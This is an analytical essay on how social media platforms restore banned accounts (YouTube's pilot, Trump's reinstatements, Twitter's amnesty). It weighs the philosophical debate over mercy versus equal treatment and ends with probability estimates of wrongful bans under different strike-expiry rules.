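YouTube has since begun testing the reverse arrangement, in which creators keep their audience but can lose their videos. *Your favorite YouTube channel could suddenly appear blank* (Oberoi, 2026) describes the experiment, which covers some channels facing termination for spam. YouTube locks the channel for 30 days, during which the creator can't upload or comment. The creator can find the offending videos and fix or remove them, subject to YouTube's review, or delete every video and unlock the channel immediately. Creators keep their subscribers either way, and can stay in the Partner Program even if they delete everything.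 If the creator does nothing, YouTube terminates the channel.

This is generous to real spammers, but it gives creators whom a classifier has wrongly accused an incentive to delete years of legitimate work. They can still appeal, but only deletion unlocks the channel immediately.

### Donald Trump's accounts

Twitter, Facebook, Instagram and YouTube all suspended Donald Trump in January 2021, after his supporters stormed the US Capitol. Twitter's ban was permanent. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, polled its users on whether to lift the ban, and restored the account after the poll ended on 19 November, according to Media Matters, a left-leaning watchdog group. The group counted at least 11 prominent right-wing accounts that Musk had restored by then.

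Meta took longer and explained its reasoning in more detail. In May 2021 the Oversight Board agreed that Meta had been right to suspend Trump, but objected that the suspension had no end date and no criteria for lifting it. Meta then set the term at two years and said it would assess at the end whether the risk to public safety had fallen. In January 2023 it concluded that the risk had fallen enough, and it restored his Facebook and Instagram accounts the next month.

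Meta attached special terms to Trump's accounts when it restored them. A new violation would bring a suspension of one month to two years, depending on its severity, whereas an ordinary Facebook user's first strike brings a warning. Meta also reserved the right to limit the reach of posts that broke no rule but undermined confidence in an election. It dropped these terms in July 2024, days before Trump became the Republican nominee, saying that voters should be able to hear from the candidates on the same basis.

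Of all these cases, Trump's return to Meta most resembles a prison sentence with parole. Meta set a fixed term, reviewed the suspension at the end and treated him more strictly afterwards. It did not call the original suspension a mistake, retire the rule behind it or ask Trump to acknowledge breaking it. Meta therefore forgave him only in a limited sense, much as users are forgiven when their strikes expire with time.

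### Twitter's general amnesty

On 23 November 2022, four days after the Trump poll closed, Musk asked Twitter's users whether to offer "a general amnesty to suspended accounts", provided that they had not broken the law or engaged in egregious spam. Fortune (2022) reported that about 72% of voters were in favour, and Musk announced the next day that the amnesty would begin the following week. Hearing (2022) observed in *Musk is running a new poll* that Musk seemed to have shelved his earlier plan for a content moderation council.

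A poll is a strange way to decide on an amnesty, because the suspended users could not vote and the people they had harassed had no more say than anyone else. Voters could only accept or reject the whole group, whose members had very different claims. Some had lost their accounts by mistake. Others had broken the COVID-19 misinformation rule, which Twitter dropped within days of the takeover, or its rules on hateful conduct. *What Are the Politics of a Platform?* (Stray, 2026) explains that the definitions in the hateful conduct rules have stayed mostly the same while the penalties have become much milder.

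The amnesty's scope also depended heavily on the word "egregious", because the poll did not define how much spam was too much. Most of the accounts Twitter suspended were spammy or fake, according to its own policy, which Kapoor, Jain and colleagues (2021) quoted in *I'll be back* before the takeover.

Outsiders had to estimate how many accounts came back. Seavey writes in *Elon Musk favors right-wing over left-wing content*, a Media Matters study, that Twitter had reportedly reinstated over 15,500 by mid-December 2022. A public list used by researchers at Florida State University had reached 52,603 by 10 March 2023. Its compilers watched the friends and followers of "seed" accounts for users who disappeared and came back. This method misses anyone with no link to a seed account, and it may count people who simply won an appeal.

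Nobody outside Twitter knows what share of suspended accounts the amnesty restored, because the list of restored accounts is incomplete. Stray writes that the amnesty restored most of them, but this is hard to reconcile with the list, which contains about half as many accounts as the 104,565 that Twitter suspended for hateful conduct in the first half of 2022 alone.

Returning users faced much weaker enforcement than before. In the second half of 2024, X suspended 2,326 accounts for hateful conduct, 98% fewer than in the first half of 2022. In *"Free Speech" Selectively Enforced on X*, OHPI, an Australian charity that campaigns against online hate, found that X had banned some returning users again, including the neo-Nazi Andrew Anglin, but that many other well-known promoters of hate had kept their restored accounts.

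### What reinstated accounts did next

*Where Are They Now?*, a student poster by Custer, Boxley and Rose of Florida State, provides the most direct evidence on the amnesty. The researchers drew a random 10% sample (5,260) from the list of 52,603 reinstated accounts and collected up to 10,000 recent posts from each. Only 2,710 of the sampled accounts (51.5%) had posted or shared anything since their return. The rest showed no visible use, and some of their owners may have moved elsewhere or forgotten the account existed.

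Among those who did post, the researchers found mainly right-wing content about American politics. This result is preliminary and deserves less weight than the activity figure. They closely read the 5,000 most retweeted posts, which are bound to differ from typical posts, and their choice of seed accounts may have skewed the list towards particular political circles. They also didn't compare these posts with what the same accounts had posted before their suspension, so the results can't show whether anyone had changed.

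Seavey reports that 28% of the 50 most followed accounts in a batch that returned in December 2022 pushed right-wing content, and presents this as evidence that Musk favoured the right. But an even-handed amnesty would also bring back more right-wing accounts than left-wing ones if Twitter had previously banned more of them.

Barrie (2022), in *Did the Musk Takeover Boost Contentious Actors on Twitter?*, found that retweets of posts by contentious right-wing users rose by 70% after the takeover and likes by 14%. For a comparison group of 933 users who had bought verification, retweets rose by 28% and likes by 4%. The contentious users were not a sample of reinstated users, so the result shows a change in who got attention on Twitter but can't be attributed to the amnesty.

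Later work reviewed by Stray found about 50% more hateful posts after the takeover, up to June 2023. The rise began before any policy changed, and some of the peaks followed political disputes. Musk also loosened several rules around the time he declared the amnesty, so it is nearly impossible to isolate the effect of the returning accounts.

Kapoor and colleagues studied an earlier group and did compare users' behaviour before and after. They started with 56,927 accounts that had tweeted about the 2019 Indian election and that Twitter had suspended by 29 June that year. By 8 October, 1,626 of them (2.9%) were active again. They collected a year of tweets from these accounts and from a control group that Twitter had not suspended, then kept only accounts that had tweeted both before and after 29 June, which left 688 restored accounts.

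They report that tweets per account fell by an average of 53.95% after restoration, while the content barely changed. Their totals show a smaller fall of 35%, from 1.08 million tweets to 707,000. The control group's total rose by 2%.

Even the 35% probably overstates the effect. The "after" period starts on 29 June, when all these accounts were still suspended, and some may have stayed locked until October, so part of the drop reflects time when users could not tweet. The group also combines users whose temporary suspensions had ended with users who won appeals and users Twitter had suspended by mistake, and there is no reason to expect a mistaken suspension to change how someone writes. The study is better evidence that returning users keep writing much as before than that suspension calms them down.

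### Retired rules or political pressure

Many critics think YouTube opened its pilot because of pressure. On 23 September 2025, lawyers for its parent company, Alphabet, wrote to the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee in response to subpoenas. According to CBS News' *YouTube to start bringing back accounts of creators banned for misinformation*, they promised a chance to return for "all creators" whom YouTube had terminated for repeatedly breaking its retired rules on COVID-19 and election integrity. They also accused Biden administration officials of pressing the company to remove videos that broke none of its rules. Within days, YouTube agreed to pay $24.5 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over his suspended account.

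Jamie Raskin (2025), the committee's senior Democrat, replied that the letter read "like a coerced confession". He wrote that the committee had interviewed 20 Alphabet employees and none had testified to coercion by the Biden administration. He grouped YouTube's settlement with Meta's payment of $25 million to Trump over his suspension from Facebook and Instagram. In a letter published by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office before YouTube settled, senators warned Google that settling in exchange for favours could break anti-bribery laws. Google replied that its code of conduct forbids employees to offer officials anything of value for an improper advantage. Android Authority wrote that the pilot amounted to "a platform abandoning its principles".

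The timing supports the critics. YouTube dropped its rule on the 2020 election in 2023 and its separate COVID-19 rules in 2024. If it wanted to readmit people because those rules had ended, it could have done so then. It made the offer later, in a letter to Congress, while the federal government was suing Google over alleged monopolies. David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the pilot but told the Washington Examiner that the government's leverage from the lawsuits could have played a part, though he had no direct evidence of a link.

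Other facts fit the pressure theory less well. The pilot is open to creators with no political profile, and YouTube refused or removed Chen, Jones and Fuentes, whose return would have pleased many of the people it was supposedly trying to appease. The pilot also falls short of the letter, in which Alphabet's lawyers promised an opportunity to "all creators" terminated under the retired rules. It offers one to "some" terminated creators and makes no special provision for that group. Chen dismissed the pilot as "lip service".

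YouTube says creators had asked for more ways to return and that lifetime terminations were hard on them. It has not apologised for the bans. According to MediaPost, a spokesperson said the company stands by its enforcement decisions, and another told the Washington Examiner that it applies its policies equally whatever a person's politics. YouTube said it changed its COVID-19 rules in 2025 because guidance from health authorities had evolved. It still polices some claims about elections, and in January 2025 it announced that it would remove false claims of widespread fraud in three past Brazilian presidential elections.

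This defence is convincing for people who broke a rule that no longer exists. Once YouTube had decided to allow such videos, keeping their makers out for life would have been harder to justify than letting them in, and anyone who objects should object to the rule change. The defence is much less convincing for someone banned for hate speech, which YouTube still prohibits. The case for letting that person return has to rest on the person. Reviewers do consider whether an applicant may continue to cause harm, but YouTube's published criteria do not mention remorse or an understanding of the rule. Twitch tries to test that understanding with a quiz. Philosophers dispute whether this kind of leniency counts as mercy.

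Musk defended his decision by citing the result of the vote, and Meta cited the public's interest in hearing from politicians. Neither argument has much to do with the people whom returning users had threatened or abused. Under both Meta's terms for Trump and YouTube's pilot, the target of a banned user's harassment has no say in whether that user comes back, unlike a copyright owner, who can retract a claim.

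## The philosophers' dispute over mercy and equal treatment

When YouTube readmits someone it terminated for breaking a rule that still stands, it is being lenient to someone who did wrong. Philosophers and lawyers have long disagreed about whether an official should ever do that. They were writing about God, kings and criminal courts, which differ from social media companies in ways that matter, but most of their arguments apply to both.

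### A puzzle about justice

Anselm, an eleventh-century theologian, wondered how God could be both just and merciful. If sinners deserve eternal death, what sort of justice gives them eternal life? Atheists have the same problem, as Markosian (2013), in *Two Puzzles About Mercy*, points out, because it arises for any judge. The American philosopher Jeffrie Murphy gave the puzzle its best-known modern form. In steps, it goes like this:

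1. Justice requires that wrongdoers get the punishment they deserve.
2. Mercy gives a wrongdoer less punishment than that.
3. So a merciful act departs from justice.
4. To depart from justice is to act unjustly, and injustice is a vice.
5. So mercy is a vice.

On this reasoning, mercy seems to come from what Murphy called "morally dangerous sentimentality". Anyone who still wants to count mercy as a virtue has to reject one of the steps in the argument.

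The philosopher H. Scott Hestevold rejects the third. He thinks a wrongdoer can deserve any one of several penalties, so a judge who may give a thief between five and ten years and chooses five is both just and merciful. Markosian objects that if the thief deserved exactly ten years, a judge who gave five out of compassion would still be showing mercy. Mercy can also spare people any penalty. To cover those cases, the range of deserved penalties would have to include no penalty at all for almost every offence, and justice would then require hardly anything.

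### What the joker is owed

Another solution is to treat what people call mercy as a more careful kind of justice. Tasioulas (2003), in *Mercy*, traces this idea to Aristotle's account of equity. A general rule can't foresee every case, so a good judge adjusts it where strict application would be unjust. The person who benefits from equity gets exactly what they deserve. The Roman philosopher Seneca instead described a leniency that removes part of a punishment the offender does deserve. An Aristotelian would consider it servile to accept less than justice demands, but Seneca thought this leniency suited emperors.

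Equity gives the person who joked about kidnapping a friend for dinner a better claim than forgiveness. Even if the wording of Meta's rule covers jokes, a rule against incitement exists to prevent violence, and punishing a dinner invitation does nothing for that purpose. Small changes to the facts change what the user can reasonably ask for:

| What the reviewer finds | Right response | Does the user deserve the full penalty? |
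|---|---|---|
| The rule covers only real threats, and this was a joke | Correction | No |
| The wording covers jokes, but the rule's purpose does not | Equity | No, although the rule prescribes it |
| The threat was real, but the writer withdrew it at once and apologised | Equity, in the form of a lighter penalty | Only part of it |
| The threat was real and deliberate, and a year later the writer has made amends and changed | Mercy, if anything | Yes |

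The paradox arises only in the last row. The row matters because someone who asks for equity is claiming something the platform owes them, while someone who asks for mercy is pleading for something it does not owe. A company that describes everything it gives back as a second chance treats the joker as someone pleading for mercy.

Equity could in principle justify a harsher penalty, since a closer look at a case sometimes shows that the offence was worse than the rule assumed. Tasioulas argues that judges should use it only to reduce penalties, because people need to know in advance what penalties they face. Raising a penalty afterwards defeats that purpose, while lowering it doesn't harm anyone's ability to plan. A platform reviewer has the same reason not to increase a penalty on appeal beyond what the published rules allow.

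Tasioulas does not think that equity covers every reason for leniency. He takes four grounds for mercy from legal practice and argues that each can justify leniency even after the judge has allowed for everything that makes the offence less grave. An offender may have grown up amid poverty or abuse that made it hard to form a decent character. A basically decent person may have done wrong under terrible pressure, as in the English case of *Duffy* (1949), in which a woman killed her violent husband after he had gone to bed. The jury convicted her of murder but recommended mercy, and she left prison in less than three years. The offender may already be suffering, like the father Tasioulas imagines who illegally failed to fit smoke detectors and then lost his whole family in a fire. Or the offender may have sincerely repented and made amends.

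### The case against merciful officials

The philosopher Ross Harrison, whose argument Tasioulas sets out and disputes, thinks mercy breaks a basic rule of reason, that one should treat like cases alike. If two offenders have done the same thing in the same circumstances, mercy lets an official spare one and punish the other. Harrison objects less to this in private life, where individuals bear the risks of their own mercy. But a state's decisions affect all its citizens, and he thinks the state must be able to justify each decision by its content.

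Dan Markel, an American legal scholar, objected to mercy on grounds of equality. In *Against Mercy* (2004), which Hessick (2025) quotes at length in *Equality and Justice*, he reasoned that the law entitles everyone to the same package of liberties, which is hard to reconcile with granting mercy to some offenders and not others. He accepted leniency based on how serious the crime was or on the offender's choice to commit it, but classed it as equity rather than mercy. He would therefore accept restoring the joker's account and object only to the last row of the table.

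Markel later worked on a long manuscript, unfinished when he died, that separates three ways of violating equal treatment. An official can discriminate, for instance by race; decide arbitrarily, for a reason as irrelevant as the defendant's name; or decide at random, as if by tossing a coin. Markel attacked American systems that leave sentencing largely to the judge because officials don't have to give specific reasons, the range of permitted sentences is wide, almost no rules guide the choice within it, and nobody can meaningfully review the result.

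### Why equal treatment may not settle it

Tasioulas replies that Harrison finds mercy whimsical because he has defined it as whim. The four grounds are features that more than one case can have. Another offender may have repented or lost a family, and a judge can respond to both offenders in the same way.

A critic might object that if repentance is a good reason for leniency, it must be part of justice, which leaves no separate role for mercy. Tasioulas thinks this stretches the word "justice" to cover every moral reason. He takes justice in punishment to concern the wrong someone did and how culpable they were. Concern for how the punishment will affect that particular person is charity, a different reason that can conflict with justice.

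Tasioulas therefore rejects the fourth step of the paradox. Philippa Foot held that calling an act unjust is a final verdict against it. But she gave "cruel" the same status, and Tasioulas points out that the two verdicts can conflict. A full sentence for the father who lost his family would be just and, in some measure, cruel. If both words were final verdicts, the judge would act wrongly whether he imposed the full sentence or reduced it. It makes more sense to treat injustice and cruelty as weighty reasons against an act, either of which can be outweighed.

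Tasioulas thinks a judge normally has a duty to grant mercy when the reasons for it are stronger, which removes much of the inconsistency that worries Harrison, but not all of it. Sometimes the reasons for and against mercy are so different in kind that neither side outweighs the other, and two conscientious judges will decide differently. An offender may then learn that a more compassionate judge would have given a much shorter sentence. Tasioulas answers that this offender is no worse off than under a system with no mercy at all, which is true but unlikely to console the offender. He concedes a deeper problem, which is that something as important as a sentence depends on a judge's personality. Rules on how officials may use mercy would help, but they would sometimes make judges act against their conscience.

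Hessick, a law professor who admired Markel, criticizes the value he put first. She contrasts rules fixed in advance, such as a speed limit of 65 miles per hour, with flexible standards, such as a ban on driving unreasonably fast for the conditions. Rules are clear and hard to apply with bias, but they always omit something. Stephen Breyer, who helped write the federal sentencing guidelines, acknowledged that the possibly relevant distinctions are endless. A rule that gives the same sentence to everyone who stole the same sum will therefore punish some people more than they deserve and others less. Hessick concludes that anyone who, like Markel, thinks punishment should fit what the offender deserves ought to prefer individual judgement to uniformity.

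A strike counter has the defect Hessick describes, since it ignores what share of an account's posts broke the rules. But her argument supports equity more directly than mercy. It shows that equal penalties can be unjust, and someone who accepts that might still oppose giving anybody less than they deserve. Hessick also agrees with Markel that judges should have to give reasons and that higher courts should be able to review them. She notes that in other countries that let judges choose sentences, appeal courts have gradually reduced the variation by settling which factors count.

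Discretion has a worse record than these examples suggest. *When Mercy Discriminates*, a 2024 essay in the *Texas Law Review*, reports that all but 13 of the 189 people President George W. Bush pardoned were white. In 1987 the Supreme Court considered a study that found killers of white victims in Georgia were 4.3 times as likely to be sentenced to death as similar killers of black victims. The Court assumed the finding was sound but upheld Georgia's death penalty system, partly because it valued juries' freedom to be lenient.

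American legislatures tried to remedy unequal treatment by taking discretion away from judges. By the end of the twentieth century every state had some form of mandatory sentencing, and many supporters on the left hoped it would end racial disparities. According to the essay, sentences became harsher, and the disparities stayed the same or grew because discretion moved to prosecutors, who decide which charges to bring. One study found that the odds of facing a charge with a mandatory minimum were about 1.75 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. A system can also achieve equal treatment by being lenient to more people.

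The essay's alternative is to define broad categories for leniency and check who benefits. President Obama's clemency initiative focused on prisoners who had served at least ten years and would have received shorter sentences under current law. Of those who benefited, 70.9% were black, 19.1% white and 8.7% Hispanic, a mix closer to that of the federal prison population than in earlier grants. In federal compassionate release, which lets some ill, elderly or otherwise eligible prisoners out early, approval rates differed by only 2.2% across racial groups. These figures are good evidence that leniency need not favour white applicants, but they show less about whether officials chose the right individuals within each category.

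Platforms don't normally know a user's race, but their discretion can shift from one person to another in a similar way. If a company forbids its reviewers to make exceptions, the important choices pass to whoever sets the classifier's threshold and decides which violations count as severe. These choices are harder for users to see than a reviewer's decision, and one threshold affects everybody.

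### The creditor, the pirate and the president

Murphy answered the paradox by rejecting its first step for some cases. A lender who is owed a thousand pounds by a poor man has a right to the money but no duty to collect it, so the lender wrongs nobody by forgiving the debt. Philosophers call this the private-law model of mercy. Murphy concluded from it that judges can't be merciful in their official role, because they have a duty to impose just sentences and no right to waive them.

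The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas defended God's mercy in a similar way. He argued that sins are ultimately offences against God, who can therefore dismiss them without injustice to anyone else. This defence works only when the person who forgives is also the person who bears the loss.

The legal scholar Perry, in *Mercy*, an essay with the same title as Tasioulas's, thinks Murphy has misplaced the freedom involved. A pirate who spares a captive shows mercy, yet the pirate never had any right to kill. What the pirate had was power that nobody else could check. On Perry's account, A is merciful to B when all of these hold:

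- A can treat B harshly or leniently, and nobody else can effectively force the choice.
- A at first means to be harsh, then has a change of mind.
- A chooses leniency with the intention of sparing B harm.

For Perry, mercy doesn't require compassion for the wrongdoer. In 1347 Edward III meant to execute six leading citizens of Calais but relented because his queen begged him to. He cared about her and not about them, but Perry counts this as mercy because Edward meant to spare them. Tasioulas would not, because he thinks the main reason for mercy has to be concern for the wrongdoer.

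Perry tests his account on the case of Sharanda Jones, whom a Texas court sentenced to life without parole for a first, non-violent drug offence. In 2015 Obama cut her sentence to the 16 years she had already served, saying that the punishment didn't fit the crime. That is a reason of equity, though American law describes presidential clemency as mercy. Since one official reversed another's decision, nobody changed their mind, and Perry concludes that a pardon is usually only an institutional approximation of mercy. Sentencing judges are even further from mercy, because appeal courts constrain them and they are making a first decision rather than reversing one.

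On Perry's definition, a person can receive mercy only if they are at someone else's mercy, which usefully makes mercy seem less attractive. He gives the example of a health inspector who can overlook violations without anyone checking. Restaurant owners then have reason to humble themselves, and the inspector has room for corruption as well as kindness. A creator who can't appeal a termination and hopes that YouTube will look kindly on an application a year later is in a similar position. Every outside body that can overrule a platform makes the platform's leniency less merciful in Perry's sense but makes users safer, and most users would presumably prefer the safety.

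### Whose debt the platform forgives

A platform is more like the creditor than a court is. Its terms give it the right to ban people but, for most violations, no duty to do so. If YouTube readmits someone who once opened a second channel against its rules and harmed nobody else, it gives up a right of its own, and Murphy's paradox does not arise.

EU and American law sometimes make a platform's position more like the judge's by requiring or encouraging it to act against repeat offenders. Platforms in the EU must also apply their terms objectively, so they have little room to act like Harrison's creditor, who forgives one debtor and not another on a whim.

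The bigger difference is who is harmed if the leniency turns out badly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a platform readmits 1,000 people it had banned for harassment. Of these, 900 never harass anyone again, but the other 100 each harass five people before the platform acts. The 900 have benefited from well-placed trust, and 500 other people have been harassed because of a decision they had no part in. The platform has also gained users, so it resembles someone who collects a fee for forgiving a debt owed to somebody else.

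Harrison tolerates private mercy because individuals may take risks on their own account. That reason fails for a platform with a billion users, even a privately owned one, because the risk falls mostly on its users. This doesn't show that platforms should never be lenient. Courts impose similar risks when they release prisoners early, and Tasioulas accepts that a merciful community will sometimes have to risk being deceived by a dishonest offender. But a judge takes that risk on behalf of a community that has some say over the courts, while YouTube's users have no say over its reviewers.

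Copyright comes closest to the true private-law model, because a copyright owner who retracts a claim gives up their own complaint. Perry describes a much graver case in which the victim could waive the punishment. Ameneh Bahrami lost both eyes when a man whose marriage proposals she had refused threw acid in her face. An Iranian court granted her demand that he be blinded in return, but she called off the punishment in 2011, when he was already in hospital for it.

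A platform could give the target of harassment some say over whether the harasser returns. Telling the target and asking for their comments would probably be safer than giving them the power to forgive, because that power would encourage harassers to pressure their targets, and one target's agreement would not protect the next person.

A ban also need not be a punishment, which Tasioulas defines as hard treatment that expresses blame. If a company bans someone purely to protect others, it should let them back when the danger has passed, and doing so isn't an act of mercy. Meta justified Donald Trump's return this way, although protection alone doesn't explain the fixed term or the stricter treatment afterwards.

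### Expiry, amnesty, reinstatement and appeal

Strike expiry almost fully meets Harrison's and Markel's demand for equal treatment, because no reviewer can favour one user over another. But no reviewer considers the individual either, so a user who regrets nothing gets the same relief as one who has changed.

A rule can still be merciful. In a later essay on artificial intelligence, Tasioulas gives the example of sentencing guidelines that treat repentance as a reason for leniency. Whether strike expiry is merciful depends on why the company adopted it. Twitch's concern for longtime streamers is closer to equity, because a permanent record punished them more than their conduct deserved. Discord's argument about teenage users is closer to mercy, because it rests on how young the person was and how they have changed since. A company that expires strikes to keep valuable users posting is acting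 from neither equity nor mercy.

Training courses try to bring the person back into consideration by testing a substitute for repentance. Montaigne, whom Tasioulas quotes, thought devotion the easiest quality to counterfeit, and a multiple-choice quiz makes it even easier to fake. The Twitch quiz can establish only that the streamer knows the rule. Twitch limits the damage from misplaced trust by cancelling the forgiveness if the streamer reoffends, which is a sensible way to be lenient when nobody can check the streamer's sincerity.

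Amnesties raise doubts about motive. Rulers have shown "mercy" to save the cost of trials, relieve crowded prisons or calm unrest. Tasioulas does not count any of this as mercy, even where the leniency was justified, because concern for the offender's welfare did not motivate it. The historian Douglas Hay argued that in eighteenth-century England, where a huge range of property crimes carried the death penalty, frequent reprieves kept an unjust system tolerable and made the people who ran it look kind.

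Twitter's amnesty of November 2022 does badly on Tasioulas's test because Elon Musk's poll asked about a class of accounts, not about anybody's circumstances. Markosian imagines a test in which someone who claims to have been merciful takes a truth serum and must then persuade the recipient of it, which requires being able to say that they acted out of compassion for that recipient. Musk could hardly say so of tens of thousands of strangers. Perry's looser definition might cover the amnesty, since Musk did mean the users to benefit, whatever else he wanted. But a new owner who undoes the previous management's bans hasn't changed their mind about them, so the amnesty would still be closer to a pardon.

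An amnesty does have one advantage over case-by-case leniency, because within a clearly defined class no reviewer can favour people who are famous, fluent or politically useful. Broad categories helped to prevent bias in Obama's clemency in much the same way. Twitter lost part of this advantage by making an exception for egregious spam without defining it, so somebody had to apply it case by case.

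Of the four, only reinstatement allows a reviewer to consider the whole person. *Mercy in Context*, another essay in the *Texas Law Review*, follows the philosopher Martha Nussbaum in comparing the merciful judge to a reader of novels, who sees an act as part of a person's life. YouTube's reviewers see the history of an applicant's channels, but it is unclear whether they may consider illness, youth or amends.

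Markel's objections to American sentencing apply well to YouTube's pilot. The pilot's criteria are broad, YouTube refused Lauren Chen without giving reasons, and no outside reviewer checks for consistency. When Tim Gionet complained of unequal treatment, nobody outside the company could show whether he was right. Hessick's defence of discretion doesn't help YouTube much, because it relies on reasons and review that the pilot lacks.

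*Showing Mercy Through a Presumption of Retribution*, also from the *Texas Law Review*, proposes a more orderly way for courts to use mercy. The judge presumes that offenders should receive the punishment they deserve, then considers systematically whether mercy rebuts that presumption. A platform could do the same by setting the ordinary penalty, asking every applicant the same questions about what has changed, and recording which answer changed the outcome. This would fit Tasioulas's view that offenders have a right to present a case for mercy, but not a right to mercy itself.

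Appeals are mostly a matter of justice. A reviewer who finds that the classifier misread a joke is correcting an error, since only wrongdoers can receive mercy. One who confirms the violation but shortens the ban may be applying equity or showing mercy, depending on the reason. Leniency for provocation is equity because provocation makes the offence less grave, while leniency for a serious illness that began after the post would be mercy. The Oversight Board wants Meta to be able to replace some permanent bans with long suspensions, and most of the arguments for that are about proportion, so they don't depend on settling the dispute over mercy.

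### Whether a machine can be merciful

Software already carries out the most common form of platform forgiveness by deleting expired strikes, and it can also follow more sensitive rules. In *The Compassionate Computer* (2023), Netanel Dagan and Shmuel Baron distinguish justice mercy, which fits into a calculation of proportionate punishment, from pure mercy, which departs from justice and is unpredictable. Leniency for someone whom a sentence would hurt unusually badly is an example of justice mercy. They argue that a deductive algorithm, which applies rules written by people, can handle justice mercy whenever a calculation can capture the reason for it. Pure mercy would mainly need an inductive algorithm, which learns patterns from past decisions.

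A platform could apply the deductive version with a program that halves a suspension if the user was under 16 at the time or had posted during a documented medical crisis. This is what Tasioulas means by a rule that embodies mercy, and it treats like cases alike. Its weakness is that Hessick's list of relevant distinctions is endless, and somebody has to think of a circumstance such as the medical crisis before the program can allow for it.

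The inductive version might train a model on the past decisions of YouTube's reviewers. The model could pick up considerations that nobody had written down, but it would also learn the reviewers' biases. A model trained on Bush's pardons would probably learn to favour white applicants, or traits that correlate with being white. A model might also get good results for bad reasons. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by checking for snow in the picture, and a reinstatement model might similarly learn that reviewers tended to approve channels with many subscribers. Pure mercy poses a further difficulty, because a model that reliably predicts when humans will be merciful has turned mercy into a pattern. Adding randomness to avoid this would make the model's decisions more like Markel's coin toss than like compassion.

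Consistency is still a strong argument for machines. Tasioulas, in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, discusses a study of American asylum cases in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%, although the system assigned cases at random. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and his co-authors call such unwanted variation noise, and note that an algorithm gives identical cases identical answers. Consistency alone guarantees little, however, since a classifier that repeats a wrong verdict on appeal is also consistent. Tasioulas replies to Sunstein that departing from a rule isn't noise when there is a good reason to depart and officials reliably recognise that reason.

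His main argument concerns how a decision is made. He sets equity and mercy aside in that essay to concentrate on judges who apply the law, but his argument bears on both. He thinks a person who faces a penalty should get the reasons that actually produced it, be able to hold the decision-maker answerable, and take part in an exchange between people who can each understand and follow rules. The essay grew out of a 2021 lecture, and one of its worries has since weakened, because language models now write fluent explanations of almost any decision. Another worry, that a text justifying a ban may have played no part in causing it, has become more serious because this is harder to notice when the text reads well.

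Answerability is harder to program. Tasioulas grants that people choose the training data and decide to deploy the system, so someone remains responsible for it. But engineers who answer for a system's general performance don't take responsibility for the decision in a particular user's case. He attributes to the legal scholar Eugene Volokh the opposing view that only results matter, so a machine should decide if its decisions persuade experts more often than a human judge's do. Volokh's view seems right for most practical purposes when the penalty is a seven-day freeze on uploads, as few people would give up accuracy to have a human who feels responsible. The case for having a person take responsibility for the decision is much stronger when a permanent ban ends someone's livelihood.

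By Perry's definition, a classifier that lets a user off isn't merciful, because it never intended to be harsh and then relented. But his account of pardons suggests that an institution using the classifier could be merciful. If software imposes a ban and a person reads the case and lifts the ban for the user's sake, the two together make the reversal that mercy requires.

McCann (2023), in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*, argues that no one exercises discretion within an algorithm itself, so an organisation that needs discretion has to leave it to the people around the algorithm. He writes about Canadian public bodies, and his examples come from Vancouver's rules on dogs. A computer can issue a dog licence to anyone who pays and fills in the form, but deciding whether a particular dog has a known tendency to attack without provocation takes judgement. Similarly, a platform's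 software can add up strikes, but deciding whether a threat was serious, or whether its writer has changed, takes judgement.

McCann warns that keeping an employee in the process isn't enough. Designers decide how the system interprets a rule without seeing how it affects people, while front-line staff see those people but may defer to the system's output. Meta says that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Whether they can exercise discretion, let alone mercy, depends on things the company hasn't promised, such as time to read the account's history, authority to choose a milder penalty than a permanent ban, and freedom to disagree with the software.

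## What models say about how long a record should last

When software deletes a strike on a date the company set in advance, nobody has to judge the case. A long record deters people who know they are close to a ban, and it catches people who keep breaking the rules at long intervals. It also gives a classifier's mistakes more time to add up against someone who has done nothing wrong.

Little formal work deals with how long platforms should keep a violation on record. *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025), which applies machine learning to abuse on social networks, describes the YouTube and Facebook penalty ladders and notes that earlier research on such systems did not cover how to choose among several penalties. It addresses which penalty to apply, not how long to remember a violation. The closest models are about tax returns, driving licences and online pseudonyms.

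### The chance of a wrongful ban

Suppose a user never breaks a rule, but a classifier wrongly gives her strikes at random, 0.5 a year on average. She never appeals, and she loses her account if she has three active strikes at once. This strike rate is plausible for a busy account. If she posts twenty videos a week, or about 1,040 a year, half a strike a year is roughly one mistake in 2,000 posts. Meta claims that it wrongly removes fewer than one post in a thousand, though not every removal brings a strike.

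If strikes never expire, only the total matters, and she can expect five in ten years. The Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen at random at a steady average rate, gives the chance that she gets no more than two:

e⁻⁵ × (1 + 5 + 5²/2) ≈ 0.125

In the other 87.5% of cases she loses the account.

With a one-year window, three strikes must fall within twelve months of each other. Take the first two years, in which she can expect one strike:

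- The chance of exactly three strikes is 6.1%, and three random dates in two years fall within twelve months of each other half the time.
- The chance of exactly four is 1.5%, and seven times in eight they include three that are close enough.
- The chance of five or more is 0.4%, and then one of the two years must contain at least three.

Together these come to 4.8%, so she still has her account after two years with a probability of 0.952. The same count over three years gives 0.921, which means that 96.7% of the accounts that survive the second year also survive the third. Later years are almost identical, so her chance of lasting ten years is:

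0.952 × 0.967⁸ ≈ 0.73

That leaves a 27% chance of a wrongful ban. The same method gives 3% with 90-day periods instead of years. The table shows the same calculation for other error rates and for a ladder with a higher threshold.

| Wrongful strikes a year | Third strike, no expiry | Third strike in a year | Third strike in 90 days | Fifth strike in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 46% | 5% | 0.4% | Under 0.1% |
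| 0.5 | 88% | 27% | 3% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 99.7% | 79% | 19% | 11% |
| 2 | Almost 100% | 99.7% | 72% | 72% |

A better classifier helps far more when strikes expire quickly. Halving the error rate from 0.5 to 0.25 cuts the ten-year risk about sevenfold with a 90-day window, but only from 88% to 46% with a permanent record. Promptly reversing half of a user's wrongful strikes on appeal lowers her risk as much as halving the error rate.

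The weakest assumption is that mistakes are independent. A single bug can cause many mistakes at once, and a classifier that misreads one video about the history of firearms, for example, will probably misread the next. For a creator whose videos are repeatedly misread, the figures in the 90-day column are much too optimistic.

### The offender who counts strikes

Under YouTube's 90-day rule, someone who breaks the rules on purpose but stops whenever two strikes are in force can collect about eight strikes a year indefinitely (2 × 365 ÷ 90 ≈ 8.1). The two-week freezes add up to about sixteen weeks a year without uploads, but the channel survives.

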